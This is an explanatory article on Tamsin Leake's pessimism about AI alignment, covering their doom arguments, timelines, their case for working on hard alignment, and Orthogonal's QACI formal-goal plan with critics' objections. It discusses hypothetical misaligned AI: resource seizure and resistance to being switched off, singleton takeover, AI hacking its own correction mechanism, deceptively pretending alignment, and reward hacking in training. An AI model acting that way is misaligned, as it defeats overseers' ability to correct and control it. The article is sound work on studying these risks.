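# Tamsin Leake's pessimism about AI alignment and their outlook on reducing the risk

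## Who Tamsin Leake is and why they expect extinction by default

Tamsin Leake is an AI alignment researcher who co-founded Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation in Europe, and serves as its head of research. AI alignment studies how to make an AI pursue goals that lead to a world people would want. Leake thinks the field is far from knowing how to do this, and that someone will probably build very powerful AI anyway. They think the likely result is "doom", their term for the permanent loss of everything people value, typically through human extinction.

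For a long time, Leake posted as "carado" on a personal blog and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites that host much of the debate about AI risk. From August to October 2022 they took part in Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers at the research company Conjecture. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted people with radically different agendas of their own. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judged that none of the five participants had met that goal, but expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

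In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that funds work on risks to humanity's future, awarded Leake $30,000. *April 2023*, the fund's grant report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the award as a six-month stipend for independent research on formal alignment and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it is to have goals and act on them). Orthogonal was founded later that year. In the founding announcement, Leake wrote that the group largely shared the model of AI risk held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone.

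Leake knew the arguments for some time before acting on them. In *a casual intro to AI doom and alignment*, a post for people outside the field, they write that they only started "emotionally worrying" when GitHub Copilot and similar tools came out. Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI first released in 2021, suggests code while a programmer types. Leake then changed what they were doing with their life. This explains their motives, but the reasoning in the post doesn't depend on what Copilot could do.

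The post has no firm date. Leake quotes Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, so the text is no older than that. They also invite readers to join Orthogonal's chat group, so they must have written or revised that part in 2023 or later.

### From an unwanted goal to extinction

Leake presents the argument as a short explanation that they find intuitive, and says that no short post could answer every objection. They hold the conclusion "not with absolute confidence" but firmly enough to think they should work on the problem.

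Leake's argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI pursue anything specific, let alone goals that cover everything people care about. Engineers lack both a perfect description of human values and a way to make an AI pursue a chosen goal, and having one would not give them the other.

The description may be shorter than it sounds. In a forum comment, Leake separates terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which serve other ends. Leake counts preferences about how to organise society as instrumental because they should change over time, and thinks an AI with the right terminal values would need no separate instruction about those preferences. But Leake concedes that people's values drift and that people confuse the two kinds, so somebody would first have to work out what the terminal values are.

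Given this ignorance, Leake infers that the first AI that is good at pursuing something will very probably pursue something people do not want. They rely on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a sufficiently clever machine to notice what is good and do it. In a later comment, Leake recommends talking about optimisation instead of "intelligence". An agent can be superhumanly good at maximising any quantity. Even if objective values existed, such an agent could ignore them and maximise paperclips, and people would die because it pursued paperclips harder than they pursued what they wanted.

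The last part of the argument connects an unwanted goal to extinction. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same intermediate things. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems would both do better with more energy, raw material and computers, and worse if somebody switched them off. Leake concludes that any AI good at pursuing an unwanted goal will try to use as many resources as possible. Those resources include everything people value, because it is all made of matter and energy, and the AI would use them even if it had no hostility towards anyone.

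The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can steer an advanced AI. Under the orthogonality thesis, a brilliant agent could want paperclips, but it doesn't follow that the first brilliant agent will want something of that sort. Leake needs two further premises to conclude that its goal is "very unlikely to be something we want". The goals people would endorse must be a small fraction of all possible goals, and developers' methods must not reliably produce one of them. A critic can accept the orthogonality thesis and deny the second premise, arguing that training already moves AI systems some way towards what their developers intend and may continue to do so as the systems improve. In the post, Leake states this premise more than they argue for it, so a reader who finds current training methods promising will find little there to change their mind.

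A critic can also question the step about resources. Extinction follows only if the AI pushes its goal to the limit and nobody can stop it. An AI with a modest, finite goal might need very little, although defenders of the argument reply that spare resources would still make its success more certain. And an AI that tries to seize resources but that people can defeat might cause a catastrophe short of extinction.

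Leake's expectation of extinction also depends on how powerful they think AI will become. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leake wrote that the outcome they most expect is an AI that becomes a singleton, a single agent so powerful that nothing else can contest its control of the future. Someone could agree that the first powerful AIs will have the wrong goals and still reject extinction as the default if they expect those AIs to make mistakes and lose, or to be numerous enough to hold one another in check.

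### How soon

Leake expects doom "sometime this decade or maybe the next", which means before 2040. They do not argue for the date in *a casual intro*, but refer readers to another of their posts, to predictions about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, and to the debate on LessWrong. The argument about goals and resources does not depend on the date, but the date affects how much time there is to act.

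The range is close to the one MIRI researchers give in *The Problem*. They say they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Both forecasts spread the probability over many years, starting with the coming year.

Leake thinks people often misread forecasts of this kind. Someone had suggested that a ten-year forecast for transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) leaves a student time for five years of study and then five years of research. Leake replied that this is true if the AI will come in *about* ten years, but not if it will come *within* ten years, which could mean nine years or one.

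Leake illustrates this with a half-life, supposing that half of all possible worlds meet their doom within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the share of worlds still standing after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/10), which is 93% after one year, 71% after five and 50% after ten. The student therefore never begins any research in 29% of worlds, is interrupted by doom partway through the planned five years of research in another 21%, and completes them in only half.

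Leake concludes that, depending on how one distributes the probability over time, one should start research as soon as possible. The numbers support the warning more strongly than this advice. On this curve, a five-year delay reduces the student's expected research time by 29%, ignoring retirement and assuming that a year of research is equally useful whenever it happens. Five years of study would therefore be worthwhile if it made the student more than about 1.4 times as productive, which is not a high bar for someone who starts with little mathematics. The student would need a larger gain under a forecast that put more of the risk in the first few years.

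Leake takes only a little comfort from the fact that humanity has survived so far. They reject the view that survival is no evidence at all because nobody could have observed the alternative. But they think survivors should treat it as weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody is left to report the worlds that ended. They say they do not have their full reasoning for this to hand.

Short timelines also give Leake one reason for hope. If dangerous AI is close, most of the people who will decide whether to build it are already in their jobs, so convincing "the current crop of major-AI-Lab CEOs" might achieve most of the delay that a broader effort could.

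### Why one safe AI would not be enough

Leake argues in *a casual intro* that even if researchers found a way to make an advanced AI harmless, most of the danger would remain, because someone else could still build a dangerous one. Other developers might not know about the method, care about it, or take the trouble to use it. They might also apply it incorrectly, or it might not work for their type of AI. Leake borrows a line from *AGI Ruin* about the need to stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months after a more careful group has succeeded.

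Leake later made the point as a joke, writing that AI alignment is hard but AI safety is easy, because one technique guarantees that your AI will not end the world: "delete it". Deleting an AI prevents it from doing harm but does not protect anyone from the AI that the next developer is still free to build.

Leake sees two ways to avoid extinction. Either everyone who builds advanced AI uses the safe method, and uses it correctly, or someone builds a powerful aligned AI that "saves us forever". Leake has mostly pursued the second in their proposals, starting with their 2022 outlook on reducing AI risk.

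Leake doubts that a frightening accident can be relied on to make developers careful before it is too late. Companies and states that saw an AI do something "scary but impressive" might decide that they should have one too. Others might conclude that doom was coming anyway, give up on safety and enjoy the profits while they lasted. Leake thinks that in our civilisation these reactions could outweigh the good a warning might do, but does not predict that they would.

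The argument's weak point is its assumption that a single failure anywhere is fatal. If many capable and well-behaved AIs were already at work when a careless developer finished a dangerous one, they might help people detect and contain it, even without universal compliance or a single guardian. That depends on how far ahead a new system can get before anyone reacts, so the disagreement is again about whether one AI can become a singleton.

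Leake is not encouraged by the state of the alignment field. They had heard estimates of 70 to 300 people working on the problem, and they describe the field as "very confused", mostly without an overall plan or agreement on what would be necessary or sufficient to solve alignment. This also shapes their answer to people who ask whose values the AI should have. They do not think an alignment team should want to align an AI to everyone, and they say the situation is too desperate to be picky anyway. They quote Yudkowsky's much lower standard of any strategy at all that gives a significant chance of there being survivors.

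### Dignity, and the case for trying

Many in Leake's circle took from Yudkowsky a way to decide what is worth doing when survival is unlikely. In an April 2022 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably not survive AI and should aim to "die with dignity". Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean real improvement in the odds of survival, even when they stay low.

Progress is measured in the logarithm of the odds of survival, with one point for each doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% earns a point, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. People with poor prospects therefore have a reason to value small real gains, and they get no credit for a plan that works only if the world is more favorable than they believe.

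Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disputed the premise. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if it does little to deserve it, and that luck could be enough. Karnofsky does not recommend relaxing. If the chance of survival is somewhere in the middle, a point of dignity raises it by 17 percentage points, compared with one percentage point if the chance is very low, so effort is worth more than Yudkowsky's picture implies.

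Leake takes earning dignity points to mean "having a positive impact". They used the idea to defend working on the case where alignment is hard, in which strong AI agents destroy what people value by default. They still thought this case very likely, and likely enough that the most useful work was there. They also argued that whether alignment is hard is like a mathematical fact, with the same answer in every possible future, so if it is hard, there are no timelines where it is easy to save instead. They used the word "dignity" again in Orthogonal's founding announcement, where they hoped for significant progress within "months to years" and "a bunch of dignity in the face of high existential risk".

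Leake is not fatalistic about this, and thinks AI could bring "a great utopian future" with a great deal of work. Their expectation of a singleton supports this hope as much as the fear, because they argue that an aligned AI in that position would notice how its own growth might harm people and would choose to do something else. In *a casual intro*, Leake first advises readers who want to help to look after themselves, because they will probably do more good, for themselves and for the world, if they do not become "too doomer". Leake then tells them to learn about alignment, and says that research is the bottleneck.

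## What Leake proposed to do, 2022 to early 2023

Leake chose their own line of research in 2022, while at Refine, and explained the choice in a long post about how to reduce AI risk, which they took as given. They also wanted to explain their growing scepticism about approaches that rely on machine learning, in which an AI system learns from data instead of following rules that people write. Leake warned that the field had no consensus on many of the post's points.

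### The problem as Leake saw it

Leake begins with a version of the "Yudkowsky-Moore law of mad science". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky's joke was that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Leake believes that the resources in general needed to destroy the world, on purpose or by accident, are also shrinking. If so, more people gain the ability to do it each year.

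Leake thought the most likely scenario was that someone would build an AI capable of recursive self-improvement. Each version would design a better one, until one became a singleton whose goals would determine the future.

Leake thought other routes to disaster were less likely. Someone might cause a plague by letting a weaker AI print whatever molecules it chose, or automated systems might start a "flash war" too fast for any human to follow. Leake also doubted that several comparable AIs would coexist for long, because self-improvement would have more and more chances to start as the AIs grew more capable.

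Leake worried that a botched attempt at alignment might produce an AI that causes suffering on a huge scale, an outcome they feared more than extinction. This is partly why Leake called the task "AI risk mitigation" and not "solving alignment". The broader name covers suffering and leaves room for solutions that do not involve alignment.

One commenter praised the post as unusually clear but did not think the danger required recursive self-improvement. People could give a powerful system a mostly worthless goal and then be unable to change it. The commenter added that practical AI seemed to be moving away from self-understanding. SayCan, a 2022 Google system that used a language model to choose a robot's actions, seemed to the commenter further from understanding its own workings than some robots of the 1990s.

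The comparison with old robots is weak evidence, since an AI that can write code could work on its successor without any built-in model of itself. But the main objection matters for Leake's later proposals. Leake rejects many alignment methods because they might not survive repeated self-improvement. If the first dangerous AI doesn't improve itself this way, some of those methods might be good enough.

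### Why one aligned AI seemed easier than coordination

Leake knew of roughly three kinds of solution. They favoured a "fully aligned singleton", an AI so robustly aligned that, given enough power, it would reliably save the world and create a utopia. They contrasted this with a mildly aligned AI, which might behave well only until its abilities suddenly grew.

Leake calls the main alternative "sponge coordination", which means getting everyone who works on AI to build only systems as weak and safe as a sponge. The sponge comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which also says there is no visible way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak problems. Leake thought it would be best if companies stopped AI development altogether, but understood why people offered them safety methods instead, since a company might accept a smaller profit but not losing all of it.

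The remaining option was a "pivotal act", by which Leake meant some other drastic step that greatly improves humanity's prospects. Leake understood why many people considered the idea toxic. It is very hard to know whether such a step would help, and AI companies might stop talking to alignment researchers if they thought the researchers wanted to harm their business. A commenter replied that nobody could fix the situation without harming some company's productivity, and compared the attempt to upgrading a bird to a jumbo jet while keeping it alive.

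Leake expected both alternatives to be temporary. Humanity would eventually want an aligned superintelligence anyway, for example to deal with a hostile one built by aliens. Until then, coordination would have to hold among small teams as well as large companies, and the number of teams able to destroy the world would rise as the resources needed to do so fell, whereas a fully aligned singleton would need only one team to succeed once.

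Suppose each of 100 developers has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is then about 37%, and with 500 developers it is under 1%. But developers' choices are not independent. A treaty, or control over the supply of computer chips, could make most of them comply together, and then the number of developers would matter much less.

Leake admits that their own option has a serious difficulty, because the careful team must finish before any careless one even though its task is harder. In the post, Leake doesn't estimate the chance of winning that race or the chance that coordination would succeed, so the ranking rests on their impression of the two. Leake also describes themselves as "thoroughly unqualified" to discuss coordination and politics, which is a good reason for them to do technical work but a poor basis for judging that the political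 route is harder. They allow that their choice might not be best for everybody.

Another commenter thought the three options would work better in combination. Coordination would provide more time, a careful laboratory would then use a limited and correctable AI to end the immediate danger, and a fully aligned singleton would come later. Leake thought it might be better to aim straight for the singleton. They agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, so an AI strong enough to protect the world would already need very robust alignment.

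Leake later argued, in the discussion of *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, that getting the first AI right could be enough. Their opponent held that people can control an AI only by continually detecting and correcting its errors. Leake replied that a "one-shot" AI would take a single action, probably launching a second AI of its own design. It could think as long as it needed before acting, and could give its successor codes that prevent errors from building up in its copies.

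The reply assumes that a sufficiently aligned AI would recognise terrible outcomes and try to prevent them, even by shutting itself down, and that a sufficiently intelligent one would succeed. It also assumes that people can build an AI that is both aligned and intelligent enough before it does irreversible damage. This last assumption is the hardest to grant, because it presupposes that they have already solved the alignment problem.

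### Why Leake distrusted methods that work on present systems

Leake pictured alignment research as filling a gap between what people know how to do, at the bottom, and a full solution, at the top. Each new idea sits somewhere in the gap, leaving work below it on how to carry it out and work above it on how to get from it to a solution. Ideas nearer the bottom are more tractable but less relevant. Leake thought researchers should start near the top, but that many instead chose something they could do with current systems and hoped it would lead toward a solution.

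The main reason was that a self-improving AI has to pass on its goals intact each time it redesigns itself. Leake saw no reason to expect this from a system that had only picked up useful habits in training. They compared humanity to the first step in this chain, since people already find it very hard to build an AI that shares their goals. An AI without a clear goal might do no better with its successor.

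Leake therefore wanted an AI with an explicit mathematical objective. In their notation, such an AI computes

argmax<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> *U*(*a*)

Here *A* is the set of actions the AI can take, and *U* is a function that gives each action a score. The expression picks out the action with the highest score. If researchers can write a *U* that really is highest for actions that lead to good worlds, they have some reason to expect good results however capable the AI becomes.

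Leake acknowledged that writing a suitable *U* might be very hard. Even with a good *U*, the AI might be aligned only eventually, and it might do harm before it understood what its goal required. Making it behave well throughout could be a separate hard problem. But Leake thought that most other approaches contained nothing that stored or pointed to human values, so researchers had no reason to expect a system to keep to those values as its abilities grew. Leake was just as doubtful about "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it. They expected such an AI to hack its own correction mechanism unless there was a good explanation of why it would not.

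Leake also worried that tractable research could do harm. A method that works on current systems may make them more capable and bring the danger closer. Someone may also be tempted to rely on it for an AI that turns out to become a singleton. Leake was starting to have this concern about interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. One reader objected that interpretability could be very relevant even if current systems are impossible to align, because it might prove that they are dangerous. Without such proof, the reader argued, their developers would have little reason to stop.

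Leake's last argument was that if aligning current systems would take fifty years and aligning a different kind of system would take five, researchers should work on the different kind. Leake said machine learning might still turn out to be very useful for building an aligned AI, but wanted researchers to work out what "aligned" means before choosing their tools. They also admitted they were partly "talking in ignorance", since other approaches might have answers Leake had not heard of.

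A commenter challenged the five-year figure, arguing that researchers had pursued the formal approach for over twenty years with very little sign of progress, and that its main founder seemed to have given up and declared doom. Leake had offered the figure only as a supposition, but the objection still counts against the argument, because Leake's comparison favours the formal route only if it is faster, and the record up to 2022 gave little reason to think it was.

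The same commenter proposed having an AI maximise human empowerment, meaning people's ability to achieve whatever long-term goals they have, to avoid having to specify human values. Someone replied that empowerment is "a really narrow target too", so a developer would still have to define it exactly and make the AI pursue it.

The reader who had questioned recursive self-improvement also doubted Leake's faith in formal methods. Leake planned to work out what alignment means, find the formal requirements that capture it, and then build something that meets them. The reader objected that this assumes a ready-made blueprint. Formal systems, the reader argued, are like any tool, powerful in some contexts and ineffective in others, and Leake still had to investigate whether formality leads to trustworthiness. The reader also doubted that a score for physical states of the world could express everything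 that matters, since many schools of moral philosophy do not define ethics in those terms.

This criticism identifies a gap in the plan. A proof that an AI maximises *U* is only as valuable as *U* itself, and no proof can establish that *U* matches what people care about. Somebody has to judge that informally. But a formal goal is written down, so people can inspect it and argue about it more easily than goals spread across the billions of numbers in a trained network.

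### Weighing the hard case against the easy one

By early 2023 AI was improving quickly, and Leake saw people changing what they worked on in response. Some had begun to "play their outs", a phrase from card games for playing as if the only card that can win the game will come up. They reasoned that if alignment is hard, everyone is doomed anyway, so people should act as if it is easy. Leake called this "not unreasonable" but thought it was wrong, and wrote a short post urging people to keep working on hard alignment.

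The post compares two quantities:

- *p*(hard) × the value we can get if alignment is hard
- *p*(easy) × the value we can get if alignment is easy

"Value" here is best understood as the difference the work makes. If humanity would probably survive an easy case without help, extra work on that case would make little difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has an 80% chance of being hard. A research group can either do work that raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points if alignment is hard, or do work that raises it by 5 points if alignment is easy. The first option adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points on average and the second adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, so the group should work on the hard case.

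If the hard case is less tractable and the group could add only half a point there, hard-case work is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. The group should then work on the easy case, even though alignment is just as likely to be hard as before. The two options are equal when the group can add 1.25 points in the hard case. Leake's conclusion therefore needs a plan with a reasonable chance of working as well as a high *p*(hard). Leake acknowledged this, saying that their own plan for the hard case seemed "workable enough" to continue.

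People who play to their outs in effect assign no value to work on the hard case. If they are right about that, the calculation supports them. Leake thought they were wrong, and also objected to the habit of mind. Leake thought people should stick with whichever plan they honestly believe could work, "rather than taking refuge in falsehood". Someone who acts as if alignment is easy may start to believe it, and will then stop noticing opportunities in the case they originally thought most likely. One commenter reported having argued against the phrase "play to your outs" a year earlier for this reason.

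The calculation also treats the two kinds of work as separate, which they may not be. Another commenter agreed with Leake that easy alignment would be thoroughly insufficient if the hard case is real, but thought that progress on it would carry over to the hard case. Even a modest overlap can reverse the result. If easy-case work in the first example also added 1 point in the hard case, its total value would rise to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 points, more than the 1.6 points for hard-case work.

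Leake's comparison also omits the option of preventing anyone from building superintelligence. *IABIED Book Review*, which discusses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for this option from the same premise, saying that if alignment is extremely difficult, people should halt progress towards superintelligence. The more likely alignment is to be this difficult, the more valuable a halt would be. Leake chose research instead because they judged in 2022 that coordination is even harder.

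### Hardness as a "logical fact"

In a forum comment, Leake claimed that there are no easier timelines to save, calling the hardness of alignment a "logical fact" that does not depend on where one is.

Leake had in mind the distinction between indexical and logical uncertainty, which they discuss in another post. Reality may contain many copies of our situation, either because quantum events split the world into branches or because the universe is so large that arrangements of matter repeat. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about which copy one is in, such as one where a coin lands heads or one where it lands tails. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that has the same answer in every copy, such as whether a theorem is true.

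Leake compares two plans for saving the world, each with a 70% chance of success. The first works only if a certain theorem is true, and the second only if somebody has a clever idea in time. If the theorem is false, the first plan fails in every copy of the world. The second will probably succeed in some copies and fail in others, because whether a person has an idea can depend on chance events. Leake prefers the second plan because some copies will then turn out well.

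If the hardness of alignment is like the theorem, a wrong bet on the easy case fails in every branch, rather than saving a few and sacrificing the rest.

The argument takes away a source of comfort, but it does not settle what to work on. Someone who doesn't know whether a theorem is true can still reasonably assign it a probability, and Leake's own formula gives some weight to the easy case. A commenter noted that the preference for spreading risk across copies depends on one's moral theory. That preference follows if each additional surviving world matters less than the one before, but the two plans are equally good if every world counts equally.

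Whether alignment is hard may not be a purely logical question either. Whether a particular method would align a particular design has the same answer in every branch, but which design developers build first, and how carefully they proceed, could differ between branches. Leake defines alignment as easy if any assumption of the hard picture is false, and some of those assumptions are about what people will choose to build.

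### Was the hard case already looking false?

Several commenters on the 2023 post thought the evidence had begun to undermine Leake's view. One wrote that the hard problem rested on "fundamentally mistaken models about the world" and looked more false by the day.

This commenter relied mainly on a technique called pretraining from human feedback. Developers usually train a language model to predict text and correct its behaviour afterwards. With this technique, they label the training text according to human preferences, so the model learns those preferences while it learns language. The commenter thought this solved almost every alignment problem at once, because it improved with more data, gave the model a simple goal with little reason for deception, and used a fixed set of text, so the model could not manipulate the people whose values it was learning.

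The evidence was much narrower than these claims. In tests, the technique made models less likely to reveal personal information and better at following PEP 8, a style guide for Python code. The commenter took the result about personal information as a sign that training could restrain an AI from seeking power. But a model that prints fewer private details has only learned to produce different text, and the tests gave it no opportunity to seek power.

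Someone else replied that a model that only predicts text is not an agent and was never the main worry. The danger, they argued, comes when developers turn the model into an agent using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks. Better early training might give that process a better starting point, but would not obviously control the outcome.

Another commenter argued more generally that what matters is how hard human values are to express in the concepts an AI already has. Older discussions had treated those values as hopelessly complicated to specify, the commenter said, but a language model seems to acquire robust concepts of them just by learning to predict text.

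Leake's defenders answered that an AI can understand human values without sharing them. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser, for example, would understand what people want and still make paperclips. A later commenter on *Alignment is not that hard* made the same point and added that a language model's ability to play a character who gives up power is barely any evidence about what a superhuman AI would do.

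This answer refutes the claim that understanding is sufficient, but understanding might still help. One commenter argued that if a model already has a good internal concept of what people value, further training may only need to connect that concept to its behaviour. This could be simpler than producing a model that pretends to be aligned, which would need long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and great skill at deception. The disagreement is then about which kind of model training tends to produce, and observations of real models can provide evidence about that.

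Later observations partly support both sides. In late 2025 a researcher at Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that models can become misaligned "entirely naturally" when they learn during training to get rewards by cheating. Developers have some ways to reduce this problem, and the researcher did not think they had yet encountered the reasons for expecting alignment to be hard. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* similarly says that parts of alignment are proving easier than people feared, but the hardest problem "remains untouched".

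## The formal plan of May 2023 and its stated odds

By the spring of 2023 Leake had a plan for alignment and colleagues willing to work on it. In the announcement of Orthogonal, Leake wrote that the group wanted to solve alignment in a way that would still hold for a superintelligence. Other organisations might "buy time" by restraining their AI systems, and Leake wanted Orthogonal to use that time for alignment research. Several researchers intended to join full time if the group could find the money.

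The group also meant to be careful about exfohazards, information that is harmful if it spreads, for example because it speeds up AI development. By default, it would publish through unlisted posts. In a separate comment, Leake discussed someone else's proposed rule that researchers who hear a dangerous idea from a colleague should keep quiet about it unless they already knew it or later discover it themselves. Leake thought the rule should ideally be a matter of degree, so that a person who would have found the idea a week later would have to keep quiet for only a week. Leake was unsure how risky this would be in practice.

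Leake, under the name carado, published *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* on 5 May 2023. The plan has two parts:

- write a goal entirely in mathematics, such that pursuing it would lead to good worlds;
- design an AI that takes a goal of this kind as its input and returns actions that pursue it in worlds like ours.

Leake calls this formal-goal alignment. The word "formal" describes the goal and not the style of the research, which need not consist of proofs.

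Both parts would be new. Leake thought the AI systems of 2023 were strange, non-agentic things to which the idea of a goal barely applied, and that trying to align them after they were built was a mistake. Leake expects the future to be decided by a "strong agent pursuing a coherent goal", or SGCA. They thought ordinary progress on current methods could produce an SGCA without anyone being able to choose its goal. Orthogonal therefore had to design one whose goal people could choose, perhaps using existing AI as a tool.

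### Working backwards from a saved world

Leake arrived at the plan by "backchaining", which means starting with an at least remotely plausible story of how the world survives and working back to find out what somebody would have to build. Leake thought this saved people from spending years on questions that might not matter, such as "what does GPT4 want?" One commenter replied that they most wanted to answer exactly these questions, because the world already contains minds that want things and studying them keeps a researcher in touch with reality.

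Working backwards led Leake to reject goals that refer to human concepts inside an AI. Leake expects an AI's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, to break and re-form as the AI learns. Suppose developers find the part of a network that responds to happy people, and make the AI maximise whatever that part detects. A more capable successor might describe the world in terms of particles or computations. The old concept might then match nothing in the new ontology, or match several things equally well, only one of which the developers meant.

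A mathematical expression does not have this problem, because the thousandth digit of π, for example, is the same whatever concepts a machine uses to think about it. Leake tests a goal by asking whether an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given that goal. A goal that passes is "eventually aligned", meaning aligned from some level of capability upwards. Leake thinks goals that rest on an AI's concepts are aligned only up to some level. Even with an eventually aligned goal, the developers would still have to make sure that the AI they launch is capable enough for the goal to be safe.

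In a long reply to the post, Roman Leventov doubted that any goal could stay aligned. He argued that alignment has to be a continuous process because people and AIs both change their values and their picture of the world. He added that an AI's mathematics could change too, since philosophers still disagree about the foundations of mathematics. The point about foundations is weak, because people get the same answer from the same program even if they disagree about what numbers are. His point about changing values is stronger, because a fixed goal can allow for change only if whoever defines the goal thinks to provide for it.

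### QACI

Orthogonal's main candidate for the goal was QACI, the "question-answer counterfactual interval". In Leake's example, a user called Cindy sits down at a computer, and a program uses her webcam and other sources to generate a gigabyte of random data, the "question". Some time later, the computer contains more data, the "answer". The question can serve as coordinates for locating this interval because such a long random string is very unlikely to occur anywhere else. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) the answer *would* have contained if the question had been "what should the utility function be?", padded with spaces to a gigabyte. Cindy cannot settle that in one sitting, but her answer can be an expression that calls for another interval, with her notes as the new question. The next Cindy starts from the same moment, remembers only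 what is in the notes, and continues the work. The chain can be as long as she needs, and the AI race outside does not advance from one interval to the next.

The design fits Leake's pessimism. They expect powerful AI to arrive long before anyone has worked out what people value, so a plan that needs that answer in advance would come too late. With QACI, researchers only have to specify where to find the answer, and a hypothetical person does the thinking that real people won't have time to do.

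Working with Julia Persson, also at Orthogonal, Leake wrote this out as mathematics. Leake and Persson consider all the universes that a program could compute and give the simpler ones more weight. Within each universe they look for pairs of functions, one of which extracts the question from a state of the world while the other puts a different string of the same length in its place. A pair counts for less if it is complicated or slow to run, or if the altered world shares little of its past with the original. In simplified form, the score of an action *a* is

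*S*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *p*(*h*) × *m*(*h*) × *s*<sub>*h*</sub>(*a*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about which universe this is and where the data lies in it, *p*(*h*) is the weight it gets for simplicity, *m*(*h*) measures how well it fits the data the developers supply, and *s*<sub>*h*</sub>(*a*) is the score that the person's answer would give the action *a* if *h* were true. The supplied data might include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code and an explanation of the plan.

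No computer could evaluate this exactly. In Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, a character from a Japanese animated series replies that the AI only has to make reasonable guesses. Nobody can compute the history of the universe up to the present, but a person can still guess whether a boy named Shinji is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle.

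Readers found many ways for the scheme to go wrong. Somewhere in a chain of millions of intervals, a truck might hit Cindy, or she might drop a cup on the keyboard and type rubbish that the AI would treat as mathematics. Leake suggested putting a thousand variations of each question to a thousand Cindys and discarding garbled answers. They had less to say about the risk that somebody else in one of these hypothetical worlds would build a paperclip maximiser, which would then write the answer itself. "i guess i have to hope this never happens", they wrote. A short interval reduces this danger, but the danger is greatest when somebody is close to building such an AI, which is the situation the plan is meant for.

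Another reader asked whether the mathematics of "what would have happened" might be wrong. Leake agreed that it could pick out the wrong data or insert the question in an unintended way, and said that much remained to be figured out. A third reader thought the scheme solved the easier half of the problem, since nobody knew how to make an AI pursue this kind of goal. Leake asked what people would do with such an AI if they had one. The reader thought the world would probably end before anyone learned how to build one.

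### "We still mostly die"

Leake largely agrees about the timing. In the theory of change, they imagine a reader objecting that nobody will finish such a novel technology before an unaligned AI arrives. They answer that the large AI organisations might merge and help once somebody has a design, but concede, "yes, we still mostly die".

Leake expected the plan to account for "most of the worlds that are saved", but not to save more than 50% of all worlds, "or maybe even >10%". They called this unfortunate, but believed it was the best anyone could do.

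The two claims sound contradictory but are compatible. Imagine 100 worlds that start out like ours, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Worlds |
|---|---|
| Doom | 92 |
| Survival because of the formal plan | 5 |
| Survival for some other reason | 3 |

The plan raises the number of surviving worlds from 3 in 100 to 8 in 100. It therefore saves 5% of all worlds and accounts for five of the eight survivors, or 63%. "Long shot" here means a plan that will probably fail but that Leake still considers better than the alternatives. The plan multiplies the odds of survival by about 2.8, which is worth about one and a half points of dignity in Yudkowsky's sense.

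Leake gives upper limits but no lower limit, so the figures do not amount to a probability of doom. They would fit equally well if the plan saved 30 worlds and other causes saved 15, or if the plan saved two and other causes saved one. Leake gives no calculation for the limits.

The statement implies that Leake expected little from everyone else. If the plan saves at most 10 worlds in 100 and still accounts for most of the survivors, then all other routes to survival combined, including luck, must save fewer than 10. Someone who thinks humanity has a 30% chance of surviving by other means could accept Leake's modest estimate of the plan but would have to reject the claim that it accounts for most of the surviving worlds. Leake's case for working on the plan depends at least as much on how it compares with the alternatives as on its own merits.

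### Why nobody has seen the dangerous kind of AI

In the theory of change, Leake addresses why no strong agents with coherent goals (SGCAs) exist if they are so dangerous and so likely. Current systems are not SGCAs, they wrote, "because in worlds in which SGCA was built (and wasn't aligned), we die", which leaves nobody to see one.

The dialogue contains a fuller version. A character explains that when somebody works out how to make an AI pursue a coherent goal and publishes the method, everyone dies shortly afterwards. Survivors therefore see only other kinds of AI, however impressive, and conclude that powerful AI looks like those. Recursive self-improvement likewise looks irrelevant because nobody outlives its discovery. The character compares this to surviving twenty rounds of quantum Russian roulette, in which a quantum event decides whether the gun fires, and concluding that the gun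 must be broken. If each round kills in one branch out of six, survivors remain in about 2.6% of the branches even though the gun works.

Leventov objected that nobody can verify that people died in parallel branches of the multiverse. He did not think the history of technology gave anyone reason to wonder why they were still alive. He also thought the argument was unnecessary, since plenty of respected people already believed that dangerous AI could come soon. Another commenter offered a more ordinary explanation for why people are still alive, which is that inventing such an AI may take more computing power, experiments and research time than anyone has yet had. In that case most worlds like ours are still intact, even if many are heading for disaster.

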